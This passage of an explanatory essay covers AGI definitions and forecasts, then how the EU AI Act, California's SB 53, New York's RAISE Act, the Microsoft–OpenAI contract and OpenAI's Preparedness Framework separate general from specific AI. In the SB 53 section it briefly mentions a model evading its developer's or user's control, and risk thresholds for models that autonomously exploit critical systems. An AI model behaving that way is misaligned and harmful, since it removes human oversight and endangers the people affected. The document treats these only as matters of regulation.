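One forecaster says AGI will exist when the average score across abilities reaches 90, and predicts 2032. The other requires a score of at least 90 in every ability and predicts 2038. They could agree on every fact and still be six years apart because they define AGI differently.

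News would also affect the two forecasts differently. If a breakthrough immediately added 20 points to memory, the first forecast would move two years earlier, to 2030, and the second four years earlier, to 2034. A breakthrough in reasoning would not affect the second forecast, because memory would still be the weakest ability.

The same choice appears in the harder Metaculus question. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every subject of the exam-style test as well as a 90% average. The version that Longterm Wiki saved from Metaculus in February 2026 requires only the average. A system that scored 92.4% in 56 of the test's 57 subjects and 70% in the other would average 92%, which would meet the February version's requirement but not Manifold's. A few mistakes in one subject's answer key could also make a system fail Manifold's version by pulling its score in that subject below 75%.

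But agreeing on a definition would not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants used terms such as "takeoff" and "recursive improvement" in similar ways but still disagreed about when and how fast these would happen.

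Getting forecasters to share a definition can also be hard. FutureSearch compared several people's dates using one definition, that machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. It admits that this definition did not quite fit some of them.

### Forecasting particular abilities

Forecasters can also predict when AI will be able to do a specific task, without referring to AGI. Respondents to the 2023 survey were asked about 39 tasks and gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch. That forecast is more useful to someone who employs web developers than a date for AGI.

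Other forecasts concern an AI's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The evaluation organisation METR maintains a widely used time-horizon benchmark for software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would have an 80% success rate on tasks of at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

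Such forecasts are useful because people can check them. The same survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, gave the longest horizon at 80% reliability as 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had a horizon of 3.1 hours, so most of the expected increase had already happened with more than seven months of the year left.

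Checks like this can reveal a consistent error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, earlier work found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks. This is some reason to suspect their AGI dates are also too late, although predicting benchmark scores and predicting AGI may require different kinds of judgement.

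Respondents to the 2023 survey also gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. OpenAI announced its proposed proof for one of these, Navier–Stokes, within three years of the survey. If mathematicians accept the proof, it will have come far earlier than most of the surveyed researchers expected.

These forecasts are not clearly connected to the questions that make people care about AGI. A model could complete eight-hour programming tasks and still be unable to manage a team. Even within programming, 80% reliability may be too low for longer work. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and any failure ruins it, the chance of success is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

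Forecasts also depend heavily on the quality of work a definition requires. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, they project that leading models will complete most text-based tasks with success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030.

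That projection and the expert panel's date of 2050 could both be right. Mertens and colleagues count work of "minimally sufficient quality" and include only tasks that language models can address. The panel's definition requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could write acceptable reports for years before it wrote better ones than a leading lawyer or economist.

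Forecasters can link a specific ability to larger consequences with a conditional forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. People can check whether AI has reached that milestone, and reconsider the larger forecast when it does, without first agreeing on whether to call the system AGI.

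## How laws and contracts separate general from specific AI

Regulators have to decide whether a rule covers a particular product, even while forecasters disagree about AGI. Lawmakers have mostly avoided the term and instead separate general from specific AI by criteria that a company can check before it sells anything, such as how much computation it used in training. A system can meet these criteria and still fall far short of most definitions of AGI.

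### The European Union's general-purpose AI model

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines a *general-purpose AI model* in Article 3(63) as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

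This definition is much weaker than AGI. It does not set a percentile for "competently" or otherwise compare the model with people, and the model does not have to learn after training, act on its own or do anyone's job. The chatbots of 2023, which the Levels of AGI grid rated only as Emerging, would meet it.

The definition also gives developers no way to check whether their model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that nobody could draw up a precise list of the required tasks, and offer an indicative test instead. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can either generate written or spoken language or turn text into images or video.

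By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A model with one billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion parameters after about 1.7 trillion. The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect proxy for generality, but developers can estimate it fairly easily.

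Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission first proposed 10²² operations. It raised the figure to 10²³ because its examples of models below that level came from academic and non-profit groups that had trained them only for research. Even so, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Claims that AGI has arrived usually concern only a handful of the latest models.

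The European Commission gives language special weight in the test because it argues that words let a model think, store knowledge and exchange it with people, while images or video alone allow fewer abilities. This resembles Agüera y Arcas' argument that predicting text is an unusually broad task. The test depends on what a model can generate rather than what it can perceive, so giving a language model a camera would not change its result.

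### Large models that are still too narrow

Passing the test does not settle the matter. The guidelines apply it to several imaginary models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold:

| What the developer trained the model for | Does it pass the test? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribing speech | Yes, because it generates text | No |
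| Reading text aloud | Yes, because it generates speech | No |
| Composing songs with lyrics | Yes, because it generates sung words | No |
| Playing chess or video games | No | No |
| Modelling the weather | No | No |

The transcriber, the reader and the composer fall outside the definition as long as they can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. A smaller model that is general would fall within it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the criterion "not an absolute rule", and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

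These examples are easy because each model does one familiar thing. A speech model that transcribes 100 languages, translates between them and summarises what people said would be harder to classify. A company could describe that as one task, language services, or as thousands. The number of operations would not settle which description is right, so officials would again have to count tasks, which the test was meant to avoid.

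The design of a voice assistant affects which of its parts qualify as general-purpose models. If the café assistant were a cascade, its speech recogniser and synthesiser would probably be too narrow, but the language model between them would qualify. A large native speech model that can discuss any subject would qualify by itself. The person in the café would have much the same protection either way, because somebody has to supply a general-purpose model in both designs.

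The supplier must document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine suppliers since 2 August 2026. Suppliers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Systemic risk

Developers have further duties for general-purpose models that pose a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. They must test these models for dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the general-purpose threshold.

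The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computation suggests, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Pointing to the model's safeguards is not enough, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

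The underlying standard is relative to the most advanced models, so it will rise as they improve. A developer whose model clearly met the standard in 2025 might be able to show that the same model did not meet it in 2028. The definition of a general-purpose model does not shift in this way, and neither do most definitions of AGI, which compare AI with people.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition in Article 3(63) and the presumption at 10²⁵ unchanged. The Commission can adjust that computation threshold, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for the year.

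### One assistant with several legal categories

The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model. Much of the rest of the Act applies to the finished system and depends on its *intended purpose*, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works well for a program that sorts job applications. The café assistant has no single purpose, so the same app can fall into different categories within an hour:

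| What the assistant does | How the Act treats it | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Judges from an employee's voice how stressed she is | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Judges a customer's mood from his voice | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 |
| Chats with someone at home | Must make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
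| Generates speech or pictures | Must mark them so that software can detect their origin | Since 2 August 2026, or from 2 December 2026 if the system was on the market before August |

The Omnibus moved the high-risk dates, which had been August 2026 for these uses, but did not delay the ban on inferring emotions at work.

That ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data, which includes the sound of a voice. Written words are not biometric data, so the ban does not cover asking a model whether an email sounds angry. The assistant's design therefore matters, because a native speech model can respond directly to a worker's tone, while the language model in a simple cascade receives only a transcript.

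The ban covers both selling a system specifically for this purpose and using one this way. A manager who asks a general assistant whether an employee sounded upset on a call could therefore break the law, even though the developer never advertised that use. The workplace ban would not apply if the employee's partner asked the same question at home.

A law based on purposes can deal with an employer who monitors staff, but it is harder to apply to a general model that picks up emotional cues in ordinary conversation. For example, an office assistant might hear frustration in a worker's voice and answer more gently. Nobody asked it to judge the worker's emotions, and it may produce no record that it did. The ability may have come from training on large amounts of speech.

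Recruitment shows how small a change in a request can alter the category. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises examples from the Commission's draft guidance. Suppose the owner of the café wants to hire a barista and asks the assistant for help:

- Checking the advertisement for discriminatory wording would not be high-risk.
- Writing a job description from qualifications that the owner has chosen could be exempt, because it is a narrow preparatory task.
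- Deciding which qualifications the job requires would be high-risk.
- Scoring the applicants would be high-risk if the owner relied mainly on the scores.

The owner could type all four requests into one conversation. The provider of a high-risk system must put risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and other safeguards in place beforehand, and adding them partway through the conversation would make little sense.

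The duties are lighter at home, but real-time speech complicates them too. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission may exempt content from marking if people consume it as the system generates it, marking is technically infeasible, and they know it comes from an AI. Some spoken replies could qualify. But if the assistant phones a restaurant to book a table, it must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for.

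### Who decides what an assistant is for

The provider of a general assistant might say that the assistant has no high-risk purpose. DLA Piper (2026) sets out this reading for products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, arguing that the user defines the intended purpose because the user determines the specific use.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a whole system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because the system's intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a manager using the assistant to choose between job applicants.

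The Commission's reading fits the Act's wording better, since Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider". It also prevents companies from advertising an assistant for every use without accepting responsibility for any particular one. But it gives them a reason to rule out high-risk uses in every document, even uses that the assistant would handle well. A product with general abilities could then have a carefully limited purpose on paper. The guidelines were a draft for consultation, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

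Under Article 25, the provider's duties may also pass to anyone who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The café owner who scores applicants with a general assistant might therefore legally become the provider of a recruitment system. Whether typing a request is enough to change a system's purpose is a difficult question, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this article.

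The Omnibus requires the original provider to help the new one, for example by sharing technical documents and known weaknesses. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The wording of the instructions can affect who is responsible and how much help they get.

The line between model and system also determines who supervises the assistant. The amended Act gives the European Union's AI Office exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If another company built the café assistant on OpenAI's models, a national authority would normally supervise the assistant and the Commission would supervise the models.

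High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An assistant may soon lose this exemption, because developers often replace the models behind it. The law does not specify whether replacing the text model behind the same voice counts as a significant change, but the earlier tests of voice agents suggest that doing so can greatly change what the product does.

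### American definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a *foundation model* as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training, including later adjustments, took more than 10²⁶ operations. That is 1,000 times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model and ten times its threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

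The Californian law uses generality and computation to determine which models it covers, but requires their developers to look for specific dangers. It defines *catastrophic risk* as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

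New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations but did not require generality. It covered any AI model of that size whose training computation cost more than $100 million, and some cheaper models derived from one. A huge model that only forecast the weather could have qualified. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, adding the foundation model requirement and the revenue threshold. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

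The general definition of AI in US federal law, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This includes both a chess engine and the café assistant. A presidential order on AI leadership, in the copy published by Counsel Stack, adopts this definition and has no separate category for AGI.

Congress has used the term, however, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. A committee can study AGI without a precise threshold, and the provision places no duties on companies whose systems might qualify. A law that imposed fines on AGI developers would need a much clearer definition.

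### AGI as a contract term

Microsoft and OpenAI made legal rights depend on AGI. After Microsoft first invested in 2019, its licence to OpenAI's technology covered only pre-AGI systems. OpenAI used the definition of AGI in its Charter and said its own board would decide when it had reached AGI.

The clause was supposed to keep the most powerful technology under the control of OpenAI's non-profit board. It also let OpenAI end some of Microsoft's rights by deciding that it had met a standard as vague as "most economically valuable work". OpenAI had a financial interest in declaring early that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft had a financial interest in disputing that.

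In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can apply this test more easily than the definition in OpenAI's Charter, but it is a poor measure of generality. A very popular narrow product could earn $100 billion, and a system with every human mental ability might never do so if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. Because the test concerned the capability to generate profits, rather than profits already earned, the companies could still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had met it.

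The companies replaced these arrangements in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The main terms were:

- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would now include models developed after AGI.
- Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
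- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

The panel was an improvement because it took the final decision away from a company that stood to gain from it. But the announcement of the October agreement gave no criteria for the panel to apply, so experts using Chollet's definition and experts using the Charter's could have examined the same system and had good reasons for reaching different verdicts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that nobody can settle a contractual right tied to AGI until someone has defined AGI, and that the choice of who defines it is a form of power.

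In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again. OpenAI's revenue payments now run until 2030, up to a total limit, whatever its technology achieves, so a declaration of AGI would no longer end them. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. Brockman's suggestion in September that people might date AGI to GPT-6 Astra therefore did not affect how long OpenAI must pay.

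Both companies had very good lawyers and access to the technology, but they still found it more convenient to use fixed dates, which removed a likely source of expensive disputes. They had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell its products through other cloud providers, so the change does not prove that the AGI clause was unworkable.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

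AI developers' own safety rules also rely on tests that do not mention AGI. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate thresholds for different kinds of danger. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating operations against reasonably well-protected targets.

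A higher level, "Critical", includes models that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

A system could cross one of these thresholds while still being far from AGI. It might be excellent at finding software flaws but unable to remember yesterday's conversation or plan a birthday party. Delaying safeguards until experts agreed that it was AGI would be a serious mistake, because the harm depends on that one ability.

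Governments have begun to measure particular abilities too. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a presidential order of 2 June that prioritises AI in cyber defence and calls for classified benchmarks for AI models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, uses a more ambitious term than AGI. But the commitments that the Associated Press and Forbes reported are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could carry out all three without deciding whether any of its systems is superintelligent, so they do not require a definition. The accord is also voluntary, so courts are unlikely to have to define the term.

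### General labels and specific thresholds

Labelling a model as general is useful because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with it. Thousands of products may use the same model, and the companies that make those products often cannot inspect it. A rule that applies to the model can require its developer to share information once, before anyone knows whether a customer will build a chess tutor or a recruitment tool. Developers can also estimate the computation needed for training before it starts, when the model has no abilities to test.

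But the amount of computation used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do. If better methods let developers get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, a dangerous model could fall below a threshold that would once have covered it. A fixed threshold may also cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. The EU can adjust its thresholds, but each adjustment takes time.

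Specific thresholds are closer to the harm people want to prevent, and they let people who disagree about AGI agree on what to test. But someone has to think of the danger first, and tests can miss an ability that appears only with better tools or prompts. When developers write the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results themselves, they face the same conflict of interest OpenAI's board had under the original contract.

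Breadth can matter even when a model crosses no single danger threshold. An assistant that is adequate at hundreds of office tasks might disrupt far more jobs than one that is brilliant at chemistry. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore want regulators to consider generality alongside properties such as autonomy. They argue that an agent that only follows a predefined workflow may need little supervision, while one that acts independently may need rigorous testing and monitoring. Applying the same standard to both would burden the first unnecessarily or leave the second dangerously under-supervised.

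California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. It uses generality and computation to decide which models it covers, and specific dangers to decide what developers must assess. This is sensible, but it leaves out narrow models. A model trained only to design toxins would not be a foundation model under SB 53, because it is not designed for generality, and it would not be a general-purpose model in the EU either. A danger threshold that applied to any AI system would cover it.
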